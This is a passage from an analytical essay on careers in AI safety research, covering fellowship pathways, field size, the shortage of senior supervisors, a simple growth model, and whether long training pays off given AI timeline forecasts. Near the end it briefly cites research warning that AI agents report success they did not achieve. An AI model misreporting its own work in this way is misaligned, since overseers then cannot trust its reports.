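The table leaves out people who took the same routes but never led research. Half of the six people whose education is clear have a PhD, but whether that suggests a PhD is useful depends on how many of the people who entered the field alongside them had one. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 20% of alumni in its 2024 survey had a PhD. If the share was the same among the people who entered alongside these six, PhD holders were four times as likely as the others to become leaders. If the share was half, they were no more likely. Nobody seems to have counted the people who entered alignment research in those years, so we can't tell which share is closer.

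Even a fourfold difference wouldn't show that the PhD made people better researchers, since DeepMind's old PhD requirement would explain some of it.

The field was also much smaller when these people started. All seven were doing research by 2022, and the earliest began in 2014. Greenblatt joined Redwood the year it was founded, and early employees of a growing organization often end up running part of it. Someone who joins a team of 40 today has more people to learn from but more colleagues competing to lead. Nanda was lucky to choose interpretability early, which would be hard to repeat in that area now but may be possible in a newer one.

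Fellowships barely appear in the table, but this is weak evidence against them. Gleave and colleagues think it typically takes five years to become a research lead, and MATS began in the winter of 2021–22, so even its first fellows finished less than five years ago. Some have been faster. The Cognitive Revolution names Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Jesse Hoogland of the research group Timaeus, and Ryan Kidd, who now co-directs MATS, among the program's alumni. These are the successes a podcast host would think of first out of 446 alumni at the time, so they show that a fellow can become a leader within a few years, but not how often it happens.

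### Moving between settings

Most researchers work in more than one setting over their careers. Scott Emmons did a PhD at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, co-founded FAR.AI and is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to Foresight Institute's *Scott Emmons*. Each move probably made the next one easier.

Established researchers also move between companies. Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded a research team on how models should behave, and then joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Others leave the companies. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) covers Josh Engels, who left Google for independent safety research in September 2026, around the time Benton left Anthropic. Like Carlsmith, who moved into a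 company, they already had experience that a new employer could use.

The main effect of all this movement on a junior researcher may be losing a mentor. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when both leaders left. It disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage resigned, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. A new hire on any of these teams could easily have had a new manager and a new agenda before finishing a second project. The earlier estimate of 120 hours of mentoring over five years at a company assumed a single manager throughout, which looks optimistic at OpenAI. PhD advisors leave too, sometimes for these same companies, but their students usually keep their dissertation topics.

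A junior researcher can ask who would supervise them if their manager left. They can also build a relationship early with a second senior person, ideally at another organization.

### Where do fellows go?

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* avoids part of the survivorship problem by starting with people who did a fellowship, whatever they did next. Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of participants and alumni from nine programs. Some, such as GovAI and Talos, focus on governance, so the results aren't only about technical researchers.

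Of the 647, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 did one afterward, which implies that 13 did both. The four programs with the most profiles differ quite a bit:

| Program | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
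| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| All nine programs | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

People seem to use ERA as a step toward other programs, while MATS more often comes last. Clay was surprised that so few people had done an earlier fellowship, and concludes that most fellows come from outside the usual sequence of programs. But he warns that people are less likely to list junior programs on LinkedIn, so the true share with earlier experience is probably higher. The figures for later fellowships are probably too low as well, since some profiles belong to people still in their first fellowship.

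The numbers for small programs are less reliable. Clay counts nine links between GovAI and IAPS, a policy institute, but only four of the 12 IAPS fellows in his main table did any other fellowship. He may have listed some people who did both only under GovAI.

Clay's most encouraging result is that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He produced this figure quickly and describes it as a rough direction more than a conclusion. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment to decide which jobs counted. The figure is close to MATS's own, but a third of his profiles come from MATS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were independent.

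The alumni Clay didn't find are a bigger source of uncertainty. He estimates that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. A commenter pointed out that he found only 218 of MATS's 446 alumni and suspected that many of the others had left AI safety and no longer saw a reason to list the program. Some may instead be senior enough to leave it out to avoid unwanted messages, but the commenter thought this was less likely. If only half of the missing alumni work in AI safety, the share for all alumni falls from 80% to between 60% and 65%, which would still be high for a career change.

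MATS's 2025 alumni survey doesn't clearly show where people work either. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that all 18 respondents from one cohort work at frontier AI companies and that 94% of them work at AI safety organizations. Some employers could count as both, but the figures are hard to reconcile with Clay's finding that most alumni in safety work at nonprofits, and a coding error seems likely.

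Neither dataset records who went on to lead research. Clay could add this fairly easily by noting each person's job title three years after their first fellowship and checking whether they supervise anyone. He also wants to estimate how many fellows would have entered the field without a fellowship, and is looking for people to help.

### Why do some people do a second fellowship?

Clay thinks it is inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows go on to another fellowship. One commenter disagreed and compared doing multiple fellowships to students doing several internships before they graduate. The commenter had found that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before.

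Some of this repetition reflects how programs divide up their time rather than slow progress. ERA and Pivotal each last two to three months, so a person who does both gets four to six months of research. About three quarters of MATS fellows stay for an extension of at least six months, but they are still counted as having done one fellowship. The extension may also explain why so few MATS alumni go on to another program.

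Other people do a second program as a step up from the first. Clay found 13 direct links between MATS and SPAR, which is part-time, and seven between MATS and ARENA, a training course in technical skills. The counts don't show which program came first, but most of these people probably did the easier one first. Trying research part-time before applying for a full-time place is a sensible way to commit gradually.

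A shortage of jobs could produce the same pattern. In the 2024 MATS survey, 39% of alumni said they would benefit from job recommendations, and 46% wanted more connections to research collaborators. But these answers don't show whether jobs are scarce, because a fellow who can't find one would want a recommendation whether they had been unlucky in a crowded market or weren't yet good enough. Another commenter on Clay's post wondered how many people return mainly for the money and would do better with a grant.

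Programs could ask returning applicants which jobs they had applied for and at what stage they were rejected. People who reached the final round several times were probably ready for a job, and a second fellowship would mostly give them an income while they waited. People who failed the research tests had more to learn, and the program could check whether they passed similar tests after the second fellowship.

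A fellow can do much the same by applying for jobs before the first fellowship ends. If they keep failing at coding, an engineering job may help more than another short research project. If employers doubt their judgment, working with a second mentor could help, but several months together would be better than another ten-week project.

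## How far does a shortage of senior researchers limit the field's growth?

Some fellows move from one program to the next because they can't find a job. Many employers say they would hire more junior researchers if they had more senior ones to supervise them. If the employers are right, another fellowship for beginners will mostly produce more people competing for the same jobs.

### How big is the field?

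*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other nontechnical tasks. Since 2010, technical staff have grown by about 21% a year and the number of technical organizations by about 24%.

McAleese used an AI search tool to find organizations, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. This method misses people who work on safety at organizations that don't call themselves safety organizations. A researcher from CHAI, the Berkeley center where Shah trained, commented that McAleese had counted ten people there when the true number was about 18, and that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese also counted only 40 people at Anthropic. By late 2026, about 70 of Anthropic's fellows had joined the company to work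 on safety, so the figure was either too low or soon out of date.

Nobody seems to have published a newer count of the whole field, and the partial figures are inconsistent. METR had 31 technical staff in McAleese's count and 35 staff in all by August 2026, which suggests slow growth. But InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) cites LinkedIn as saying that job postings related to AI safety rose 91% in the year to October 2026. LinkedIn's category is much broader than alignment research and seems to include people who write child-safety policies. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the field was growing by about 25% a year, but he took this figure from McAleese's work, so it isn't independent evidence.

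### How many trainees are there for each job?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. A field of 600 people that grows by 21% in a year adds about 125 jobs. If 5% of the existing staff also leave, there are about 155 openings, or one for every 13 to 16 fellows.

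The real ratio can't be that bad. MATS now runs three cohorts a year. If each has about 120 fellows and 75% end up in AI safety or security, MATS alone places about 270 people a year, far more than 155. Some do policy work or independent research, but McAleese's count must still miss many jobs. The number of fellows also overstates the number of people looking for work, because some are still students and others do more than one program. Even with four times as many openings as the count implies, there would still be three or four fellows for each.

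Competition for jobs is probably getting worse. Kidd said in January 2026 that applications to MATS were growing 1.4 to 1.7 times a year. If applications grow 1.5 times a year and jobs 1.25 times, the number of applicants per job doubles in about four years. Part of the growth may come from advertising, which MATS had only just started, and from each person applying to more programs, so the number of people who could do the work may be growing more slowly than applications.

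### What employers told MATS

Teichman's interviews for MATS in late 2025 are the main evidence that supervision is the constraint on growth. His interviewees said that a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality suffers, and that growing too fast can overwhelm an organization's existing seniors. Redwood's first two years are an example. This is why even organizations with money to spend mostly hire people who can already work on their own.

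Because senior researchers are scarce, a bad hire uses up supervision that an organization can't spare, so organizations rely heavily on references. Some told MATS Research that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether a fellow can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

Training a beginner takes a lot of a senior researcher's time, and the beginner may then leave for an AI company that pays more. Few organizations therefore want to pay for training, although all would like to hire the people who will be senior researchers in 2031. Each employer's caution makes sense, but together they may be making the shortage worse.

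MATS has an interest in this finding because it trains juniors and vouches for them, and its summary of the interviews ends with a request for donations. However, the finding isn't entirely convenient for MATS, because it implies that employers will struggle to absorb more fellows. Employers have an interest too, since lacking supervisors sounds better than choosing not to train anyone. The summary also gives Teichman's impressions but no counts, so readers can't tell how many of the 23 interviewees complained about supervision.

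Some support comes from outside MATS. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) reports that Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, told Business Insider that METR would like to be many times larger and can raise the money, but can't find the people. METR was offering up to $503,000 a year. But Barnes was talking about talent in general and didn't say that METR would take on more juniors if it had more supervisors.

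### A simple model

A rough calculation shows what growth in the number of seniors depends on. Suppose each senior researcher supervises k juniors, training takes T years, and a share p of the juniors become mentors themselves. Each year 1/T of the juniors finish, so each senior produces pk/T new seniors a year. If a share d of the seniors leave the field each year, then:

growth in seniors per year ≈ pk/T − d

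If each senior researcher trains three juniors at a time, training takes five years, 30% of juniors then become mentors and 5% of seniors leave each year, the number of seniors grows by 13% a year. This is only an illustration. Gleave estimates that it takes five years to become a research lead, but nobody seems to have measured what share of juniors become mentors or what share of seniors leave each year.

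The formula also leaves out the time it takes to train juniors. Those who finish this year started five years ago, when a growing field had fewer seniors to take them on. The last column of the table corrects for this delay.

| Juniors per senior | Share who become mentors | Growth, ignoring delays | Growth, with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 13% | 10% |
| 5 | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| 5 | 18% | 13% | 10% |

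Having each senior researcher supervise five juniors instead of three makes the field grow much faster, but only if each junior is still as likely to become a mentor. With five juniors, each gets 60% as much of the senior's time. If a junior's chance of becoming a mentor falls in proportion, from 30% to 18%, five juniors produce no more mentors than three. Research on group size in other sciences is too mixed to show whether this would happen.

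For the number of seniors to grow by 21% a year, as fast as technical staff in McAleese's count, each senior would need to supervise about 4.3 juniors, or 6.6 with the delay. That is more than the typical MATS mentor has but well below the 10 to 20 people that Kidd says some managers at OpenAI oversee. So the field could probably keep growing at its current rate if large groups trained people as effectively as small ones.

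MATS could help measure what share of new researchers go on to supervise others. Its first fellows took part in the winter of 2021–22, so by early 2027 it could report how many of them are supervisors five years later. The early cohorts were small and unusually committed, so the share for today's fellows might well be lower.

### Does fast growth attract weaker people?

The share of juniors who become mentors also depends on who enters the field. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic claims that the typical MATS fellow has become weaker over the last few cohorts, and that half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival by the time the program ended. Kidd replies that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores have all consistently risen.

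Someone who took part in both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had gone down slightly. They met fewer people in the later cohort who impressed them a lot, but the earlier cohort also had more very weak people, and most of the later fellows were seriously worried about AI.

The critic and Kidd are measuring different things. Fellows could easily have become better programmers while understanding less about AI risk, and a future mentor needs to know which results matter for safety. The coding scores do little to settle the disagreement, since they were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings among the fellows MATS admitted. Mentors' ratings are better evidence, but MATS has changed its mentors as well as its fellows, so ratings from different cohorts may not be comparable.

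Another commenter worries about how fast the field is growing. If a field grows slowly enough, newcomers have time to learn from their colleagues before they teach the next group. At 21% annual growth, about one in six people joined within the past year, even if nobody leaves. A team that triples every year, as Kidd said Anthropic's alignment science team was doing, will find it much harder to pass on what it has learned.

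Kidd thinks the field can cope with weaker applicants by keeping standards high for grants and advanced programs. He also expects growth to do more good overall, even if it lowers the average quality of researchers. That seems right if weaker researchers just do less useful work, but less clearly so if they take up scarce supervision that stronger juniors would otherwise get.

### Were there too few mentors?

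The MATS fellowship has had more offers of mentorship than it can use, which suggests that senior researchers aren't short of time for juniors. For winter 2024–25, would-be mentors wanted nearly three times as many fellows as the program had room for. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, according to Kidd.

Not all of these people would have been good mentors. But even if only half of the 223 places they offered were with good mentors, MATS would have had about 110 good places to choose from, and it could fill only about 80. So a shortage of part-time mentors did not limit the program's size.

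MATS's choice of mentors is disputed. One commenter on Kidd's essay accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on what he saw as the real problems in alignment. He later agreed that he had two people in mind, and called MATS the best-run organization he had come across. Kidd said these were tough decisions, which MATS made with advice from experts in the mentors' fields. A junior researcher who shares the commenter's view of what matters may have trouble finding a mentor even when there are plenty of applicants.

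Mentoring a fellow is also much easier than employing a junior researcher. A mentor spends a few hours a week with a fellow for a few months, and MATS handles the rest. An employer has to supervise someone for years, find them new projects and deal with any problems. A researcher at Google DeepMind may be happy to mentor two fellows but have no power to create a job for either. The field can therefore have spare mentors and still be short of supervisors.

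This makes fellowships easier to expand than jobs. MATS says it moved to three programs a year to expand capacity, which uses some of the spare mentors. But unless employers can supervise more people, the change also increases the number of fellows who finish each year and can't find work.

### Money, hiring limits and managers

Money doesn't seem to be the main problem for well-known organizations. Kidd reports that hiring managers, like Barnes, say they have the money and a clear need but can't find people who are good enough. He thinks a fast-growing team has to ask whether a new hire is worth the extra management and could soon manage others.

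New organizations may find money harder to get than established ones like METR do, because grantmakers need more time to judge an unknown founder's plans. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, only a few dozen people worldwide make grants in AI safety, too few for the field's needs, and many of them are fairly junior. If so, the field is short of experienced grantmakers as well as experienced researchers.

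Headcount limits were the obstacle to growth at some of the larger organizations Teichman interviewed. These organizations already had senior researchers with time to supervise, so adding another would not have helped.

Selection may also be wasting talent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet often leave places empty. Reviewers facing thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. With applicants' permission, programs could share the names of strong candidates they had no room for, which would cost little and require no more mentors.

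Organizations also lack research managers and operations staff. According to the same review, an organization without a good head of operations may be unable to grow, so hiring one could let it take on several more researchers.

Pay is a rough test of which explanation is right. If supervisors are scarce, employers should offer senior people high salaries while capable juniors struggle to find jobs. That is roughly what is happening. METR's top salary is over $500,000 and Redwood's top range goes up to $850,000, while some fellows do a second program for a few thousand dollars a month. But nonprofits would also have to pay senior people this much if they were just competing with AI companies for them.

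A funder could test this explanation more directly by paying for an extra research manager at some organizations and not at others, then comparing how many junior researchers each group hired over the next two years. For now, the evidence suggests that a shortage of supervisors limits how many junior researchers the established nonprofits can hire. That shortage doesn't explain why fellowships leave places empty, or why some large organizations don't hire when they have supervisors to spare.

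### University and engineering jobs

Career advisers at 80,000 Hours accept that mentors are scarce, but they say this matters far less to people who enter the field through ordinary academic or software engineering jobs, which they recommend anyway. A machine learning professor or an engineering manager at a technology company can teach someone to run experiments without knowing anything about alignment, and these supervisors greatly outnumber the senior people in AI safety.

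This is a good reason for a beginner not to give up after a fellowship rejection. But training elsewhere solves only part of the problem, because a beginner can learn to program and use baselines almost anywhere but still needs someone to teach them which results matter for safety. University groups account for only about 125 of the roughly 600 people in McAleese's count, and some of these are students. PhD places have also become harder to get. Someone who trains elsewhere will at least need less supervision when they join a safety organization, which is what these organizations say they want.

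The supply of academic supervisors depends partly on how many stay in academia. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking publications to US employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of academics who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% between about 2010 and the early 2020s, and most did not return. In 2021, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in universities.

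These figures overstate the loss of mentors, because Akcigit and colleagues count anyone who has published a paper as a researcher. Many of the people who left were young, and some were presumably new PhD graduates taking jobs. But the data end in 2021, before the AI companies' most expensive hiring.

Three years after moving to a company, researchers were also writing about 65% fewer papers a year, relative to similar researchers who had moved between universities. Students elsewhere therefore have less of their work to learn from. Alignment researchers who join a company's safety team may still publish more than the average researcher who moves to a company, but they will often need permission to publish.

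### What happens to students when professors leave?

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied how such departures affect students. They found 211 cases between 2004 and 2018 in which AI professors at North American universities left fully or partly for industry. In 149 cases the professor joined a company, and in the other 62 they founded a startup. Gofman and Jin then measured how many graduates of each university started AI companies and how much money those companies raised.

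Fewer students founded AI companies when their university had lost more tenured AI professors four to six years before they graduated. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures was associated with about 5% fewer founders and 20% less early funding. The effect was stronger for students with master's degrees and PhDs than for undergraduates. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect, and neither did the loss of professors without tenure.

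The timing suggests that students suffer most when a professor leaves before they arrive, because they never learn from that person. Gofman and Jin also found no sign that the departures deterred strong PhD applicants, whom they identified by prestigious fellowships. Other information technology startups from the same universities were unaffected, so a general decline there is an unlikely explanation.

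The German PhD students Waldinger studied, by contrast, were harmed when they lost professors partway through their degrees. One possible reason is that most of the dismissed professors had to emigrate, while a professor who joins Google can still see students or keep a part-time university post. Founding a company is also a very different outcome from becoming a good researcher. Still, both studies suggest that losing senior people harms those who would have learned from them. If the same delay applies to alignment, the damage from professors who leave in 2026 may not show until students graduate around 2030 to 2032.

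Joint posts could reduce the damage. Fortune reported in 2025 that some professors work part-time for a company and still train graduate students. Professors disagreed about whether such posts were becoming rarer, and one at New York University said companies were now offering millions of dollars for full-time work.

A professor who joins a company's alignment team may supervise as many people as before, and may mentor fellows as well. But companies mostly hire people who can already work independently, so the professor will probably train fewer beginners.

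### What could increase the supply of mentoring?

Research managers could let each senior researcher supervise more juniors. Suppose a senior has five hours a week for supervision, and each junior needs half an hour of research advice and another half hour on planning, deadlines and careers. The senior can supervise five juniors alone, or ten if a research manager takes over the second half hour. Each junior would still get the same amount of research advice, so their chance of becoming a mentor shouldn't fall much.

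Google already separates the jobs of research manager and senior researcher to some extent, according to Kidd, and MATS does the same. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a great research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, which widens the pool of candidates. But managers need to know enough to notice when a project is stuck and tell the senior researcher. A manager without this knowledge may take up everyone's time in meetings without helping the research.

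Recruiting senior scientists from other fields would work faster than training juniors. If a field has 100 seniors and recruits five more from outside each year, its growth rate rises by five percentage points at first. In the simple model, the share of juniors who become mentors would have to rise from 30% to 38% to produce the same increase. The pool of possible recruits is also large. Akcigit and colleagues count about 18,000 AI researchers in US industry in the decade to 2021. One percent of them would be 180 people, almost a third of McAleese's figure for technical AI safety.

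A few programs now aim at experienced people. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a paid Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and M3, a fellowship that pays senior security professionals. Kidd expects senior researchers to be the main source of new ideas in alignment, and thinks the people best placed to develop an entirely new approach are typically experts in another area.

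Senior researchers who move into alignment from other research areas already know how to supervise and how to tell when an experiment has gone wrong. But they lack a sense of which problems matter for safety, and they may be confident enough to teach juniors their mistakes. They could supervise their first few juniors jointly with someone who has worked on alignment for years. This would take some of experienced alignment researchers' scarce time at first, but much less than training a beginner for five years.

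Better references could help employers find the juniors who need the least supervision. Employers told MATS Research that ordinary academic references are of little use, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They suggested that fellowship mentors fill in a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Some also suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but leave little time for research.

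Employers may learn less from a standard form than they hope. The scores that MATS already collects from mentors mostly reflect one overall impression of each fellow. Mentors would also be tempted to inflate the scores once they knew that jobs depended on them. It might work better to ask mentors how a fellow compares with everyone else they have supervised, and what kind of help the fellow needed most often. MATS could then compare each mentor's past evaluations with how the fellows did in their next jobs, and tell employers which mentors had judged accurately.

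## Is a long apprenticeship worth it if AI soon does much of the research?

Gleave estimates that training a research lead takes about five years, so a beginner who starts now will be ready around 2032. The training is worthwhile only if people still have useful research to do by then. Gleave and colleagues think the training looks unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world within five years. Someone who expects this in ten years would still have about five years to contribute as a lead. Gleave and colleagues add that new research agendas may not be very useful if current safety approaches are nearly good enough, because the most valuable work would then be implementing them.

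### A worked example

Suppose a junior researcher can either take a job now and do one unit of useful work a year, or train for five years and then do three units a year. The "useful period" is the time when human alignment researchers still make much difference. It could end because AI does the research better, or because companies have already built the systems that matter most.

The table gives the total useful work on each path. A student who spends the PhD on an unrelated topic does no useful work during training, while one who does alignment research throughout might do half a unit a year.

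| Useful period | Start now | Train first, unrelated topic | Train first, alignment research throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 years | 7 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 10 years | 10 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 15 years | 15 | 30 | 32.5 |

The student with the unrelated topic catches up after 7.5 years, because 3 × (7.5 − 5) = 7.5. The alignment student catches up after 6.25 years. If a student's research is worth as much as a junior employee's, the student gives up no useful work during training and pulls ahead once the useful period exceeds five years. So the choice of PhD topic matters most to people who expect the useful period to last six or seven years.

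The result also depends heavily on how much the training helps, which nobody has measured. If the trainee does nothing useful during training, a program that lasts L years and multiplies the value of later work by m breaks even mL/(m − 1) years after it starts. Five years of training that doubles the value of later work breaks even after ten years, and a one-year fellowship that raises it by 30% breaks even after a little over four.

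The example also understates the output of people who start now, because they learn on the job. If their work is worth two units a year after the first five years, the student with the unrelated topic needs ten years to catch up, and the alignment student needs 7.5.

### How long is the useful period?

Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades, partly because they are about different things. In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In an earlier interview, covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg defined minimal AGI as an AI agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which could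 also develop new scientific theories, three to six years later.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) answered questions about a commercially available AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

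Neither forecast is about alignment research. Most people can't do alignment research, so a minimal AGI might not be able to either. And AI could take over machine learning research many years before it outperforms top lawyers and accountants.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a more relevant milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that it will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. People could still be useful after that point, since companies could use both.

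This forecast rests largely on METR's recent estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of the forecasters had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, so the forecast could easily change again.

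*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that AI will soon do much of the research. Owen and Bye asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These are early results for a single technique, and stronger models have come out since October. But inventing a technique and showing that it works is much closer to a research lead's job than most coding tests are.

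The slowest forecasts also deserve some skepticism. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The 2026 panel shows signs of underestimating progress too. Its median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours. Still, forecasters who underestimate the next year of progress could be right about 2050.

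Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January that 2033 was a decent central estimate of AGI's arrival for MATS to plan around, with a 20% chance of AGI by 2028. If the useful period ends in 2033, someone who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 has about six years. In the example, starting work would produce six units and doing an alignment PhD would produce 5.5, a difference too small to show which is better.

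With forecasts this far apart, planning for a single date is a mistake. Suppose the useful period is equally likely to last 4 or 15 years. Starting now produces 9.5 units on average. Training on an unrelated topic first produces 15 on average, because it yields 30 units if the period is long and nothing if it is short.

Kidd thinks AI may be more dangerous if it arrives sooner, because people will have had less time for technical research and policy. That would be a reason to put more weight on short periods. In the example, a year's work in the short scenario would have to be worth nearly four times as much as a year's work in the long one for starting now to be the better choice. Someone who thinks a disaster is likely in the short scenario, and that one more researcher could help prevent it, might reasonably accept that figure.

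He also thinks that slow research agendas may be worth starting even if AGI is near. AI might later do decades of research in a short time, and the more people understand about a problem beforehand, the easier it will be to hand over to AI. If he is right, work by human researchers keeps some of its value after AI takes over the research. That helps people who start now, but also a student whose dissertation lays the groundwork for such an agenda.

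### What is happening to junior work

The people Teichman interviewed in late 2025 expected demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years, and judgment, work with people and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important, according to MATS Research. Senior engineers were already getting more out of AI tools than juniors. In a later discussion, Teichman said that AI companies still wanted iterators, but that AI would largely replace their skills in a few years. He hadn't checked how well the predictions in the 2024 MATS report had held up, and suggested looking again in two years.

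In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when a PhD student who starts in 2027 would still be in their first year.

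The agents are still unreliable, though. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November. Working without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). A junior researcher who can spot the failures is still useful, but many beginners lack the skill to do so.

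At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research as a whole. By late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Either AI's contribution grew quickly or the two statements are based on different standards.

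The 88% figure is less reassuring for juniors than it sounds, because "human involvement" would include both one senior engineer steering ten agents and ten juniors each writing part of the code.

AI may already be reducing employment among young people in other jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is little direct evidence about alignment jobs, and MATS fellows are typically older. But if companies hire fewer beginners for ordinary software jobs, fewer people will be able to enter alignment by that route.

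### Learning judgment when AI does the exercises

Employers want more judgment just as AI is taking over the work that used to teach it. Junior researchers learn to be suspicious of results that look too good by doing things like spending a week finding out why one disappeared on the second run. If an agent gives them a finished graph instead, they may never learn that the first run was a fluke.

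Experiments on learning with AI give some support to this worry. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers completed tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and a random half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the biggest gap on debugging questions. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average. Those who used it to ask about concepts scored much better than those who had it write all the code, but participants chose how to use it, so the higher scorers may have been stronger engineers to begin with.

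How the AI responds also matters. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students, some of whom used a chatbot to practice mathematics. An ordinary chatbot raised their practice scores by 48%, but they then scored 17% lower than other students on an exam without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores. But it didn't clearly improve exam scores either, so it mostly helped students while they were using it.

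Both studies tested skills that people can learn in a few sessions, whereas research taste takes years. Critics could also fairly object that a test without AI measures the wrong thing, because researchers will always have AI. That objection is weaker for debugging, because researchers most need that skill when the AI has made a mistake and failed to detect it.

A sensible compromise is to do the first few experiments of each kind by hand and then delegate the rest to an AI agent. Writing down a prediction before the agent runs each experiment takes about a minute and would still give the researcher some practice in judgment.

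### Can AI replace a mentor?

The opposing view is that AI makes a long apprenticeship less necessary by letting beginners test many more ideas. Coding agents have lowered the engineering barrier to research, according to The Cognitive Revolution's notes on the interview with Kidd. If AI cuts a six-month project to two months, a PhD student could finish 30 projects in five years instead of 10 projects. By the measure used earlier for mentors' verdicts, 30 reliable results provide about as much information as 250 verdicts from a mentor who is right 70% of the time.

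The gain shrinks if the agents make mistakes that the student doesn't catch. If one result in ten is wrong, 30 projects carry only about as much information as 16 reliable ones. Owen and Bye warn against trusting an agent's own report of success in their subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In 2024, before agents were this capable, Gleave and colleagues made the related point that working faster gives researchers more "training data", but they still have to learn from it, and much of that learning comes from the people around them.

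AI could also judge every idea itself, at any hour, and its judgment may already be good enough to help. When Lifland and colleagues restricted their model to scenarios that fit METR's estimate, AI typically had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That date is inferred from a model, not measured, and it's hard to reconcile with Owen and Bye's result, although judging someone else's idea may be easier than coming up with one. Even a mediocre second opinion would help a beginner with no mentor, as long as it was clearly better than chance.

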